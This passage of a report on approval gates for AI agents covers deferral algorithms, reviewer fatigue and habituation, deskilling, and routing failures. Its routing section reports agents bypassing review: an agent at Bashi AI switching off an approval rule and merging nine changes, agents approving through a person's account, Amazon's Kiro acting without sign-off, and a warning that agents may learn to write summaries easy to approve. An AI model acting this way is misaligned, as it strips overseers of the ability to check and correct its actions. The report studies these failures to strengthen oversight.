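Unlike the standard training method, DeCCaF needs only one reviewer's verdict per training case. A shared model can learn from all the analysts' verdicts that a certain kind of application is hard to judge, then adjust for each analyst, whereas a separate model for each analyst would learn only from that analyst's verdicts. DeCCaF considers reviewers' capacity only in step 3, so nobody has to retrain the models when a reviewer goes on holiday. The developers train the program on all kinds of cases, including ones that people would normally review, because it may have to handle them when reviewers are away.

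DeCCaF weights each training case by the cost of getting it wrong, so a missed fraud counts for more than a false alarm. But step 4 counts every case in the batch equally, which causes a problem when the stakes differ between kinds of case. If every deletion has a weight of 100, the weight cancels out when the model estimates how often the engineer is right about deletions. In the example above, the estimates would still be 90%, 99%, 55% and 60%, and DeCCaF would give the deletion to the generalist. An approval gate should minimise total expected cost instead, which is a small change to the last step.

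The developers tested DeCCaF on a public data set of a million artificial bank-account applications. These were modelled on real ones, and 1.1% were fraudulent. An automated check flagged suspicious applications, and nine simulated analysts reviewed most of them. The comparison method trained a separate model for each analyst and gave each case to the highest-scoring analyst with time left. The table shows the average cost of errors per 100 alerts, with a missed fraud counted as 1.

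| Cost of a missed fraud relative to a false alarm | Alerts | Random assignment | Separate models | DeCCaF |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 88 times | Fewer | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| 88 times | More | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| 17.5 times | Fewer | 4.0 | 3.63 | 3.4 |
| 17.5 times | More | 3.5 | 3.55 | 3.19 |
| 3.5 times | Fewer | 12.2 | 11.13 | 10.2 |
| 3.5 times | More | 6.0 | 5.23 | 4.85 |

DeCCaF's developers report that it reduced costs by 8.4% on average, apparently relative to the separate models. It did significantly better than those models in every scenario except the one in the first row. The developers credit the shared model, but the two methods also assign cases differently, so the test can't show how much of the gain came from each change. The separate models did no better than random assignment in half of the scenarios, which suggests that a router can easily be too poor to justify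 its complexity.

The first two rows are the closest to an approval gate, where a miss may be 100 times as bad as a false alarm. In those scenarios, both methods did worse than chance at predicting which analysts' verdicts would be right. Any gain probably came from choosing which cases to leave to the program.

The models trained on about 2,900 verdicts per analyst, all on cases with known answers. At two seeded tests a day, a reviewer would need almost six years to provide that many. But the last two steps work with any estimates, even a simple table of each person's accuracy on each kind of action, so a company could use them long before it had enough data for the models.

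The DeCCaF paper also warns that the best analyst may get the hardest cases and then look worse in performance reviews. It suggests regularly giving everyone some randomly chosen cases and judging people on those. Seeded tests would serve the same purpose at an approval gate if everyone gets tests of similar difficulty.

### When the queue sets the price

DeCCaF plans a batch of cases that have already arrived, but agents propose actions one at a time and can't wait for the end of the day. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (October 2026) cites DeCCaF but instead assigns a higher value to a reviewer's time when the queue is longer.

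In its model, a language model answers questions and attaches a confidence level to each answer. The system either gives out the answer or puts the question in a queue for people. Let *h* be the share of answers at that confidence level that are right, and let *c* be the cost of a wrong answer. The system defers when

*c*(1 − *h*) > *M*(*b*),

where *M*(*b*) is the marginal cost of deferral when *b* questions are already waiting. It includes the cost of the review and everything that a longer queue adds to later costs. Later questions wait longer, and the system has less room to defer a more doubtful one. The system calculates *M*(*b*) by working backward from the end of the period.

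The arithmetic is simplest for the last question of the period. In the paper's main tests, a wrong answer costs 1, a review costs 0.25, and each waiting question costs 0.03 per round. People complete one review in 35% of rounds. The marginal cost for the last question is then

*M*(*b*) = 0.25 + (0.03 / 0.35) × (*b* + 0.65).

| Questions already waiting | Marginal cost of deferral | Defer if the model's accuracy is below |
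| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.31 | 69% |
| 4 | 0.65 | 35% |
| 7 | 0.91 | 9% |

The queue holds eight questions. When it is full, the system gives the model's answer, however doubtful. An approval gate that worked this way would allow risky actions whenever reviewers were overloaded. A gate should instead work out whether allowing or blocking the action would do less harm, then compare that harm with the burden of a review. It would then block dangerous actions when the queue is full.

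Simulations with different costs show how much depends on the speed of the reviewers:

| Chance of completing a review in each round | Average accuracy threshold for deferral | Final answers that were right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 27% | 77% |
| 60% | 66% | 91% |
| 100% | 88% | 99% |

The average queue was shorter than one question at every reviewer speed, because the system asked slower reviewers fewer questions. So a short queue doesn't mean people are reviewing everything they should.

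Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, apply a similar idea to social media. Facebook reported 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers in 2023, or four million posts per reviewer. In their model, a program immediately keeps or removes each post, decides whether a person should check it, and chooses which waiting post a person reviews next. It sends a post to the queue if

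*βrℓ* ≥ *Q*,

where *r* is the expected loss per period without a review, *ℓ* is the number of periods for which people would see the post, and *Q* is the number of similar posts already waiting. The constant *β* sets how much avoidable loss justifies lengthening the queue.

Because *r* measures avoidable loss, this rule can differ from sending people the borderline cases. Suppose half the posts of one kind do 0.1 units of harm and the other half do 0.1 units of good. These posts look borderline because their average is zero, but the best automatic choice loses only 0.05 per post. Now suppose 99% of the posts of a second kind do 1 unit of good and 1% do 50 units of harm. These posts are beneficial on average, so the program would keep them, with an expected loss of 0.5 per post. Reviewing one of them is therefore worth ten times as much as reviewing one of the first kind. Many agent actions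 probably resemble the second kind, since they are nearly always useful but occasionally disastrous.

In a simulation by Lykouris and Weng, the number of reviewers dropped from nine to two for a fifth of the time. Their rule lost barely more than a theoretical benchmark with the same staffing. Rules that ignored the queue lost far more, even one that adjusted to the number of reviewers on duty.

### Learning only from the cases people review

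Both methods have to learn how often the program is wrong, but they get evidence only from the cases they send to people, because nobody checks the answers the system accepts. When the system does send a question to a person, the right answer arrives only after the question has waited in the queue.

A system that relies on simple averages can make a mistake it never corrects. Suppose the language model is right 60% of the time at some confidence level, and the system sends answers at that level to reviewers whenever their average accuracy so far is below 69%. There is about a 22% chance that the first three answers reviewed are all right. The average is then 100%, so the system stops sending such answers for review and gets no further evidence that the average is too high.

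KL-PBD, the algorithm in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, avoids this by starting out pessimistic. It assumes an accuracy of zero at every confidence level and raises the estimate only as evidence accumulates. After *N* checked answers, of which a share *ĥ* were right, it uses the lowest accuracy *q* for which

*N* × kl(*ĥ*, *q*) ≤ log *T* + log log *T*.

Here *T* is the total number of questions in the period, and kl measures how badly an accuracy of *q* fits the observed share. Over 100,000 questions, ten right answers in a row raise the estimate to only 25%, and reaching 71% takes about 40. Until then the system keeps asking people, unless the queue is too long.

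The researchers tested KL-PBD with two small language models on school mathematics, competition mathematics and medical exam questions. They had each model answer every question 20 times and used the agreement between its answers as the confidence level. They measured regret, the extra loss compared with a system that knew the model's true accuracies from the start. They also proved that total regret grows no faster than roughly the square root of the number of questions, so the average regret per question shrinks toward zero.

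On the mathematics questions, a system that treated 90% agreement as 90% accuracy was competitive with KL-PBD over 100,000 questions. On the medical questions, agreement was a poor predictor of accuracy. Even when all 20 answers agreed, the larger model was right only 79% of the time and the smaller one 68%. Relying on agreement there led to 20 to 65 times the regret of KL-PBD+, a less cautious version of the algorithm. KL-PBD+ had the lowest regret in all six tests, sometimes a quarter of KL-PBD's, so the original was more cautious than necessary.

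Lykouris and Weng show that favouring uncertain cases for review isn't always enough to get them reviewed when different kinds of case compete for the same reviewers. In one simulation, the system assessed each post by the highest loss consistent with the evidence, which favours review. But posts of one kind stayed visible ten times as long as posts of another, so they always had the longer queue and took up all of the reviewers' time. People never reviewed any posts of the other kind, so the system never learned that 95% of them were harmful. The rule was based only on the loss a review would prevent on the current post, and left out what the system could learn from that review about later posts.

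Their solution is to prioritize a post when it isn't yet clear whether posts of that kind are harmful on average, with at most one such post waiting at a time. An approval gate could do the same for a new tool by reserving a little reviewer time for actions about which almost nothing is known.

### Queues for reviewers who make mistakes

The reviewers in both queue models never make mistakes. Lykouris and Weng leave open how to schedule reviews when quality depends on a reviewer's skill. If reviewers are right only a fraction *r* of the time, a review saves *c*(*r* − *h*) instead of *c*(1 − *h*). With *r* at 90%, the threshold for an empty queue in the example above falls from 69% to 59%.

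Mistaken verdicts also corrupt what the system learns. A reviewer who approves every action without reading it creates a record in which the agent is always right. The system then raises its estimate of the agent's accuracy and sends fewer actions to reviewers. To prevent this, an approval gate should learn from seeded tests and specialists' checks, and not treat ordinary approvals as proof that the agent was right.

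Both models also use a single queue for all reviewers, so neither can be used to choose who reviews each action. A natural extension would give each reviewer a separate queue and a penalty that rises with its length, then send each action to the reviewer with the lowest sum of expected error cost and penalty. In the deletion and refund example, the deletion should go to the engineer until the engineer's penalty exceeds the generalist's by more than 35. Neither paper tests such a rule, and using it would still require measuring how much a reviewer's judgment worsens as requests pile up.

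## How the volume of requests changes a reviewer's judgment

A reviewer's accuracy may start to fall long before they reach their capacity limit, and the limit alone doesn't account for that decline. The remedy depends on why accuracy falls.

### Fatigue, habit, over-reliance and loss of skill

Developers often speak of "approval fatigue", a term that Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses for people who stop paying close attention to what they approve. The term covers at least two problems. Reviewers may be tired, in which case they pay less attention until they rest. They may also have formed a habit of approving by reflex because almost every earlier request was safe, so they do it even when rested. Over-reliance on automation and loss of skill can also lead to approvals that look careless.

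| Cause | What goes wrong | What should help |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fatigue | The reviewer is too tired to concentrate | Breaks and shorter sessions |
| Habitual approval | The reviewer approves without reading | Fewer routine requests |
| Over-reliance | The reviewer reads the request but trusts the agent's judgment over their own | Recording a verdict before seeing the agent's explanation |
| Loss of skill | The reviewer reads carefully but no longer knows enough to spot the danger | Regular work without the agent |

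Seeded tests could help tell these causes apart. If a reviewer's score recovers after a break, the cause is probably fatigue. If the score improves when the software hides the agent's explanation, the reviewer was probably relying too much on the explanation. A reviewer who fails even when rested, attentive and working alone has lost the skill or never had it.

Poor information can look like any of the four. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 user reports and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, people had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the approval request gave too little information. One request was to run a file called setup.py, which looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the file contains. If reviewers can't see that code, rest and practice won't help them judge the request.

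### Anthropic's test of 1,053 people

In August 2026, Anthropic published a test of how well people catch dangerous commands. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor, and they knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

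The testers blocked 143 of the commands (13.6%). Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reports that the check blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers blocked 6 that the check allowed. The rest of this table follows by subtraction:

| | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
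| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If the system had required approval from both the check and the tester, it would have blocked 943 commands, only 6 more than the check alone. The testers blocked about 15% of the commands that the check caught but only 5% of those it missed. So the commands that got past the check were probably harder for people to catch too, and sending everything the check allows to an ordinary user would add little protection.

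Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the check's rate stayed flat. This is the most direct evidence that volume matters at an approval gate, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people. If people who click quickly had seen more requests before their test, that would explain part of the fall. Anthropic doesn't report how the vendor chose when to test each person.

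Even early in a session, testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands. Sending fewer requests to a reviewer who rejects only 5% of dangerous commands might bring that rate back up to 17%, which is still very poor. Most of the failure must have some other cause, such as not knowing what the command did, not caring about a test environment, or habits from earlier work.

The result doesn't show that people in general are worse than the check, because nobody matched the testers to commands they were competent to judge, and the testers had no data of their own to lose. Anthropic doesn't report false alarms for either the testers or the check, so the result measures only sensitivity. Anthropic also sells the product that contains the check. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) agreed that constant requests make people approve carelessly, but pointed out that the check would still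 have let through 11% of the commands.

Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that customers depend on. This advice is consistent with the test, which didn't measure how well specialists judge rare requests in their own field.

### What people do in normal use

According to Anthropic, people in normal use of Claude Code approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. Anthropic sees this difference as a sign that many people approve single commands by reflex.

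That is plausible, but the two rates measure different things. Even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly every command if few were dangerous, and people can reject a plan just because they prefer a different design. The 39% shows that people read plans closely enough to disagree with them, but not that they would notice a harmful step.

Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point reduced the number of requests by turning off permission checks or choosing "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that 25% of interactive sessions started with the checks off. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. However, users chose their own settings, and the two groups may have been doing different work.

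*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) surveys how products reduce the number of requests. Besides offering "always allow" settings, products may let the reviewer approve a whole plan instead of each step, or use sandboxes, which confine the agent to an isolated area but help only if configured correctly. The survey describes screening by risk as the only approach that could combine few requests with high security, but found no product using it. Anthropic's automated check now seems to be an example of such screening.

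### Tiredness or habit?

Fifty permission requests are not much work compared with what some professionals do in one sitting. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, studied 360 specialists who read breast X-rays from about 1.07 million women. The share of cancers they caught did not measurably change as they read up to 200 cases without a break of 20 minutes or more. False alarms became rarer, and the share of women they called back for more tests fell from 4.7% to 3.2%. Their average time per case also fell, from 74 seconds at the start to 55 by the 200th case.

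The specialists seem to have become less ready to raise the alarm, but no worse at telling cancers from healthy tissue. This did little harm in their case, but a similar shift could be harmful elsewhere. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues cite a Norwegian study in which, over the first 100 cases, detected cancers fell by about 5% and false alarms by 19%. The specialists in the English study also chose their own pace and breaks, whereas an agent's request interrupts someone who is busy with something else.

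Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, tested for fatigue among nurses on a Swedish medical advice line. They compared nurses late in a morning shift with nurses taking calls at the same time who had just started an afternoon shift. They also compared calls before and after breaks. Nurses who took shortcuts when tired would be expected to give their own most common urgency rating more often, or to rate cases as more urgent to be safe. In every main test, the data favoured no difference by more than 22 to 1. The study did not measure whether the ratings were right.

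Other research does find an effect. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* covers 23 articles, including an analysis of about 606,000 earnings forecasts in which financial analysts became less accurate as they issued more forecasts in a day. Andersson and colleagues object that researchers in this field seldom commit to a hypothesis in advance, which makes it easy to find some pattern that fits. They committed to theirs in advance, so their study probably deserves more weight.

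Breaks may also improve reviewers' comfort more than their accuracy. *Take a break* studied two-hour sessions of reading breast scans. A break reduced how tired readers felt and the signs of tiredness in their blinking, but it did not significantly change their accuracy. The paper notes that the readers were experienced and that the sessions may have had too few cases.

The best field evidence for habit comes from code review. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) analysed 11,429 reviews from about seven months by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests (proposed code changes) from AI agents. Between the first and last tenths of people's reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and the average number of comments on specific lines fell by 22%. The median wait for a review rose from 3.9 hours in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 13.5 hours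 in the later half, perhaps because of a growing backlog.

The researchers favour habit as the explanation, partly because approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the same period, which rules out reviewers becoming more lenient about everything. But better agents would produce the same pattern, since reviewers would approve more of their code and find less to comment on. The researchers acknowledge they had no direct measure of code quality. Seeding the code with defects of constant difficulty would show which explanation is right, because a reviewer who has only learned to trust better code should still catch them.

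### FALCON: accuracy that depends on past work

Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, build fatigue into the choice between a program and a person. In their method, FALCON, a reviewer's accuracy depends on *n*, the number of cases the person has already reviewed in the session. It first rises as the person warms up:

*w*(*n*) = *w*₀ + (*w*₁ − *w*₀)(*n* / *n*₁)².

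Here *w*₀ is the starting accuracy and *w*₁ is the peak, which the person reaches after *n*₁ reviews. From then on, accuracy falls along an S-shaped curve toward a floor, *w*₂:

*w*(*n*) = *w*₂ + (*w*₁ − *w*₂) / (1 + e^(*k*(*n* − *n*₂))),

where *n*₂ is the midpoint of the decline and *k* sets how steep it is. With one of the paper's example settings and a session of 100 cases, accuracy starts at 90% and peaks at 100% after five reviews. It is about 96% after 20 reviews, 85% after 38 and 73% after 60.

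Because each review makes later ones less accurate, the router can't decide each case separately. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat the session as a constrained Markov decision process, a standard model for a series of choices in which each choice affects the next situation. The situation consists of the current case and *n*. If the router chooses the person, *n* rises by one, and if it chooses the program, *n* stays the same. The aim is to get as many right answers as possible while keeping the number of human reviews between a minimum and a maximum. In simplified notation, training maximises

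*R* − *λ*₁ × max(0, *N* − *N*max) − *λ*₂ × max(0, *N*min − *N*),

where *R* is the expected number of right answers and *N* the expected number of reviews. If the router uses people too often, training raises the penalty *λ*₁, and if it uses them too rarely, training raises *λ*₂. The router learns by trial and error over many simulated sessions with different fatigue curves.

The table shows accuracy averaged over every possible split of the work between program and person, as a percentage.

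| Data set | FALCON | Best earlier method |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Small photographs, 100 categories | 74.0 | 71.0 |
| Photographs sorted by emotion | 64.4 | 63.3 |
| MiceBone | 86.1 | 84.6 |
| Chaoyang | 84.1 | 83.2 |

FALCON's advantage depended on how quickly people tired. After training for each pattern of fatigue, FALCON led by about five points on the small photographs when people's accuracy fell quickly and by less than one point when their accuracy stayed high.

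All the reviewers were simulated. As a check, Zhang and colleagues took a curve from a 1997 study in which radiologists' detection rate fell from 78% to 66% over 100 breast X-rays. FALCON still did best when the simulated reviewer followed that curve. But the much larger study by Taylor-Phillips and colleagues found no such decline, so a router that assumed one would withdraw good reviewers too early.

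The simulation also makes every review equally tiring and allows no recovery within a session, so it can't show when to schedule a break. At any given moment, the simulated reviewer is equally accurate on every case, which leaves out the differences in competence that matter most for routing. An organisation could still apply the basic idea with little effort. Its software already records how many requests each person has answered today, so it could compare their seeded-test scores at different counts before assuming how accuracy changes with volume.

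### When more review lets more danger through

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) applies a similar idea to agent actions. Turan labelled 125 actions by a coding agent, most of them chosen to be hard to judge. The labels marked 42 as safe and 83 as needing a person's approval or an outright block. The paper's model treats all 83 as dangerous. Fixed rules or a language model give each action a risk score, and a gate sends every action at or above a threshold to a person and allows the rest.

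The reviewer's reliability, the chance of stopping a dangerous action, depends on the number of reviews *n*:

*r*(*n*) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *n* − *C*)).

The reviewer is perfectly reliable for the first *C* reviews, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further review until reliability reaches 20%. If *C* is 25, the reviewer has a 50% chance of stopping a dangerous action at the 50th review and a 20% chance from the 65th onward.

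In the simulation, sending everything to the reviewer was never the safest choice:

| Capacity *C* | Safest share to review | Danger let through at that share | Danger let through if the person reviews everything |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

A gate that sends too few actions to the reviewer lets dangerous ones go ahead unreviewed, while one that sends too many uses up the reviewer's best attention on safe ones. Under this formula, adding safe actions to the queue can increase the total danger let through, but adding dangerous ones never does. A better risk score would therefore help more than a lower review rate by itself.

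The order of requests also affects how many dangerous actions get through. If *C* is 25 and all 83 dangerous actions come first, a person who reviews everything would, by the formula, let through about 37% of them, compared with 42% at the best review rate in Turan's simulation. No real risk score sorts actions that well, and an agent in the middle of a task can't always wait. But a gate could at least hold back routine requests while the reviewer is dealing with a risky one.

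Turan's percentages are no guide to how much review a real team should do. Turan says that they come from a simulation and that the shape of the fatigue curve is an assumption. Assuming such a steep fall in reliability makes some limit on review almost inevitable. The gate can only allow an action or send it to a person, so it can't spare the reviewer by blocking the worst actions itself. The model also starts with a perfect reviewer, while Anthropic's testers blocked only about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session.

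Turan also tests whether reviewers would agree on which actions are risky. A language model labelled all 125 actions in each of three roles: a cautious reviewer, a pragmatic one and one strict about compliance. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was moderate, with a kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe and the cautious one only 45. Turan concludes that no single set of labels is correct. But the roles were designed to differ in their tolerance for risk, so the kappa doesn't measure how much real engineers would disagree.

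### Does using agents erode the skill to oversee them?

Over months, volume might also affect what a reviewer knows. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". Good oversight takes knowledge of the subject, critical thinking and a sense of what the agent is doing. People keep these abilities by using them, and they get less practice as agents take over more of the work. They are then least prepared when something unusual goes wrong. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this as an irony of automation.

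Mitchell and colleagues add that poor reviews could also make the agents worse. If developers train agents on people's approvals, and tired or unskilled reviewers approve whatever sounds confident, the agents may learn to write confident summaries that are easy to approve. This seems possible, but the paper presents it as a risk and doesn't measure it.

Some of the evidence is indirect, including developers' own accounts of boredom and a study that found weaker brain connectivity in people writing essays with a language model. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2026) is more directly relevant. It studied cancer specialists' use of AI for a year and reports that AI eroded expertise while increasing efficiency.

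Colonoscopy allows a more direct test, because doctors can work with and without an AI system that points out possible growths. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a Polish study of 19 experienced doctors that compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after their clinics introduced the system. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study wasn't randomised, so differences between patients or seasonal changes could explain some of the fall.

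The strongest empirical reply is a Norwegian trial by Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of colonoscopies before AI and 27.2% after its removal, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Less experienced doctors found such growths more often while using AI, but after its removal their rate was not clearly different from the start. Some of them did fewer than 30 procedures in the last phase, so their result is less certain.

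There is some evidence that AI can help people learn. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, looked back at the records of six doctors and found that those who had trained with AI did better in later colonoscopies, though six people are too few to settle much.

Working with AI therefore does not inevitably cause skill loss. But the doctors in these studies still performed every procedure themselves, and the AI only pointed things out. A developer whose agent writes and runs all the database commands gets much less practice and may lose more skill. The risk seems to come from no longer doing the work rather than from reviewing it, so a database engineer who reviews an agent's commands but still manages databases by hand may not lose any skill.

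Mitchell and colleagues recommend having reviewers regularly work without AI, rotating them between tasks, and using seeded tests to find out when someone needs a break or retraining. They warn that these tests are a form of workplace surveillance and that employers could reuse the results to judge people's performance. For approval gates, unaided work probably matters most in areas where the agent now does nearly everything, because without it the team may lose the only people who could judge the agent's actions.

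## How risky actions reach the wrong reviewer, and what prevents it

A company can employ someone who would recognise a dangerous action and still let the action through because that person never sees it. In a routing failure like this, an unqualified person decides whether to allow a risky action, or nobody does. Training the qualified reviewers or giving them more breaks won't fix it, since the action doesn't go to them. Misrouting a risky action is a failure even if the action turns out to be harmless, so an organisation can look for such cases in its records before one does damage.

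### How routing fails

Sometimes the gate misclassifies an action as one that needs no review. Kiro, the Amazon coding agent involved in the 13-hour interruption, normally needed two people to approve its changes. Gizmodo, citing the Financial Times, reports that Kiro was working with an engineer who had unusually broad permissions, and that the system treated the agent as an extension of that engineer, so Kiro could make the change without approval. Amazon blames a misconfigured role (a set of permissions), which it says could have caused the same problem with any tool. It also says the event affected only one service in one of its 39 regions. By both accounts, the agent's permissions were too broad. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to production systems.

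A router can also rely on an outdated record of who knows what. *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation* (Rigby, Rogers and colleagues, 2023) describes software at Meta that suggested reviewers for code changes. The software relied heavily on who had last edited the changed lines, so it kept suggesting people who had moved to other projects.

When the qualified people are busy, the work may fall to whoever is left. The BBC's *Portsmouth hospital missed lung cancer cases* reports that inspectors at a hospital in Portsmouth, England, learned that junior doctors were responsible for reviewing chest and abdomen X-rays, though they had complained that they lacked the training. No radiologist or suitably trained clinician had formally reviewed 23,000 chest X-rays from the previous 12 months, and three patients suffered significant harm. The BBC doesn't say who had looked at those three patients'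 X-rays. An approval gate creates a similar problem if it sends database commands to the generalist on call whenever the engineer's queue is full.

If the gate sends a request to a whole team, each member may assume that a colleague will answer. Psychologists call this the bystander effect. Engineers at Meta often assign a code change to a team, sometimes because they don't know who on it should do the review. Rigby and colleagues suspected that assigning changes to teams was slowing reviews.

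Some software can approve a request automatically if nobody answers it before the time limit. lvlup-sw's *Approval Flow*, the documentation for a small workflow tool, describes this as an option for low-risk decisions. By default, the agent software OpenClaw blocks a command that needs approval when it can't reach anyone, but it also has a setting that allows every such command.

An agent can also split a large change into parts that look harmless. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes how this could happen at Bashi AI, a London startup where Manji is the technical lead. In October 2026, agents there divided a redesign of the web interface into eight pull requests, and one engineer approved all eight within ten minutes. An agent then merged seven of them into the eighth in 58 seconds, creating one change of 1,325 lines across 56 files. The company's software required a new approval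 before the combined change could enter the main code, and the same engineer approved it about half an hour later. Without that rule, nobody would have had to review the combined change, although the records can't show how closely the engineer examined it.

Finally, whoever proposes an action may be able to choose who reviews it, or to avoid review. Authors at Meta pick their own reviewers, and the software only makes suggestions. Agents at Bashi AI could avoid review because they worked through people's accounts, including one that could change the approval rules. On 25 September an agent switched off the rule that required administrators to get approval. It and its helper agents merged nine changes without approval before it switched the rule back on about two hours later.

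### Meta's three trials

Rigby and colleagues tested remedies for three of these problems in randomised trials on Meta's engineers. The trials are some of the best field evidence on choosing reviewers, although the reviewers were judging code changes, most of them presumably written by people.

| Trial | Size | What changed | Main result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spring 2022 | 82,000 code changes | Suggestions used recent reviewing activity | One of the top three suggestions reviewed the change 73.2% of the time, up from 59.1% |
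| Winter 2023 | 28,000 authors | Busy reviewers ranked lower | The top suggestion's recent reviewing time fell by 18%, and accuracy fell by about 5 points |
| Spring 2023 | 12,500 authors | The software named one person when the author had asked only a team | Time in review fell by 11.6% |

The 14-point gain in the first trial was in predicting who would review a change. Rigby and colleagues counted a suggestion as accurate if one of the suggested people later commented or acted on the change, whether or not that person was good at finding its faults. The new software gave the most weight to how long a candidate had recently spent looking at the author's earlier changes (34%) and how many reviews the candidate had been assigned (31%). Having worked on the same files counted for only 5%. If an author always asked a lenient friend, software like this would learn to suggest the friend. A router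 trained on past assignments at an approval gate would likewise repeat old routing failures.

Part of the gain may also have come from speed. The new software was much faster, so authors saw the suggested names before they had chosen someone. They clicked on a suggestion for about 20% of the changes that had one, up from 17%.

For the second trial, the researchers divided each candidate's score by

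e^(0.1*w*),

where *w* measures the time the candidate had spent reviewing in the past seven days. Each extra unit of workload therefore lowers the score by about 10%. The software reordered only the five best candidates, so it couldn't suggest people just because they were idle.

The researchers first tested this on records of 1.2 million past reviews and predicted that the top suggested reviewer's workload would fall by 73% and accuracy by 21 points. In live use, workload fell by 18% and accuracy by about 5 points. If the least busy candidate was unsuitable, authors looked further down the list, and the share who picked the top suggestion fell from 30% to 20%. Reviews didn't get measurably faster. Microsoft had reported that a similar method improved review time by 14% to 21%, while Ericsson had tried one and decided not to adopt it.

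The historical test was wrong because it treated whoever had reviewed a change as the right answer and assumed that new suggestions wouldn't alter anyone's choice. At Meta, the author of a change could ignore a bad suggestion. If an approval gate assigns reviewers automatically, no one can do that, so a router that favours idle people could do more harm than the live trial indicates.

In the third trial, the software assigned each review to one of the top three candidates, chosen at random. Reviewers didn't spend measurably less time on each change, which is some evidence that they weren't rushing. The trial had no group in which the software always named the top candidate, so it can't show whether the random choice had any effect beyond that of naming one person.

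None of the trials measured how many defects reviewers caught. A reviewer who approved every change within a minute of receiving it would have improved the third trial's main result. The check on time spent might have revealed this if enough reviewers had done it.

### Who reviews code written by agents?

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests from agents in fairly popular public projects. It found no recorded review for 61% of them. AI tools were the only recorded reviewers for 59% of the rest. Only about 16% of all the pull requests had a person among their recorded reviewers.

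Much of the neglect behind that figure seems to depend on the project rather than on who wrote the code. In projects that had pull requests from both agents and people, a person took part in reviewing 30% of the agents' changes and 31% of the people's. But about 26% of people's comments on agents' changes were instructions to an AI tool, such as telling it to fix something, compared with 2% of their comments on other people's changes. Some developers may also have checked an agent's code without leaving a record.

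Records can also show a human review that may not have happened. *Collaborator or Assistant?* (2026) found agents recorded as approvers on only 54 pull requests, or 0.24% of those merged. In 33 of the 54, a person had already finished reviewing and the agent only carried out the merge. But the records show only which account approved, and an agent may have been using a person's account. At Bashi AI, all 263 changes that entered the main code between 3 and 16 October had an approval from an account other than the author's. For 71 of them (27%), an agent had submitted the only valid approval through Manji's account, so a search for agent accounts would have found none of these approvals.

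Manji made some of these decisions and left others to an agent, but kept no record of which, so many of the 71 approvals may be real human decisions. They also come from one company with a three-person engineering team, so the 27% figure is weak evidence about other companies. The case does show that records can indicate full compliance with a rule requiring a second person when nobody knows whether one took part.

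Some reviewers have suggested sending risky changes to the right specialist or decision-maker. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 people with experience of code review. Of the 171 usable answers about what rule their team should adopt for AI-written code, 15.2% proposed this kind of routing. One respondent wanted a domain owner to review any change that touched permissions or passwords. More people wanted limits on where AI could write code at all (36.8%) or evidence suited to the type of change (33.3%). Nobody has tested whether these rules would catch more defects.

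### Blocking when the right person isn't there

An organisation can set a minimum competence for each kind of action and block the action if no available reviewer meets it. Let *X* again be the average loss from allowing every action of that kind, *Y* the average loss from blocking them all, and *c* the cost of a review. If blocking them all is cheaper than allowing them all, a reviewer with specificity *b* is worth asking only if their sensitivity is above

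1 − (*bY* − *c*) / *X*.

Suppose an action has a 20% chance of being dangerous, and the costs are as before: 100 for a miss, 5 for a false alarm and 0.5 for a review. *X* is then 20 and *Y* is 4. A reviewer who allows 95% of safe actions has to catch at least 83.5% of dangerous ones, or the organisation should block the action without review. If a miss costs 1,000, the minimum rises to about 98%. To show with 95% confidence that they meet the lower minimum, a reviewer would have to pass 17 seeded tests in a row, compared with about 180 for the higher one.

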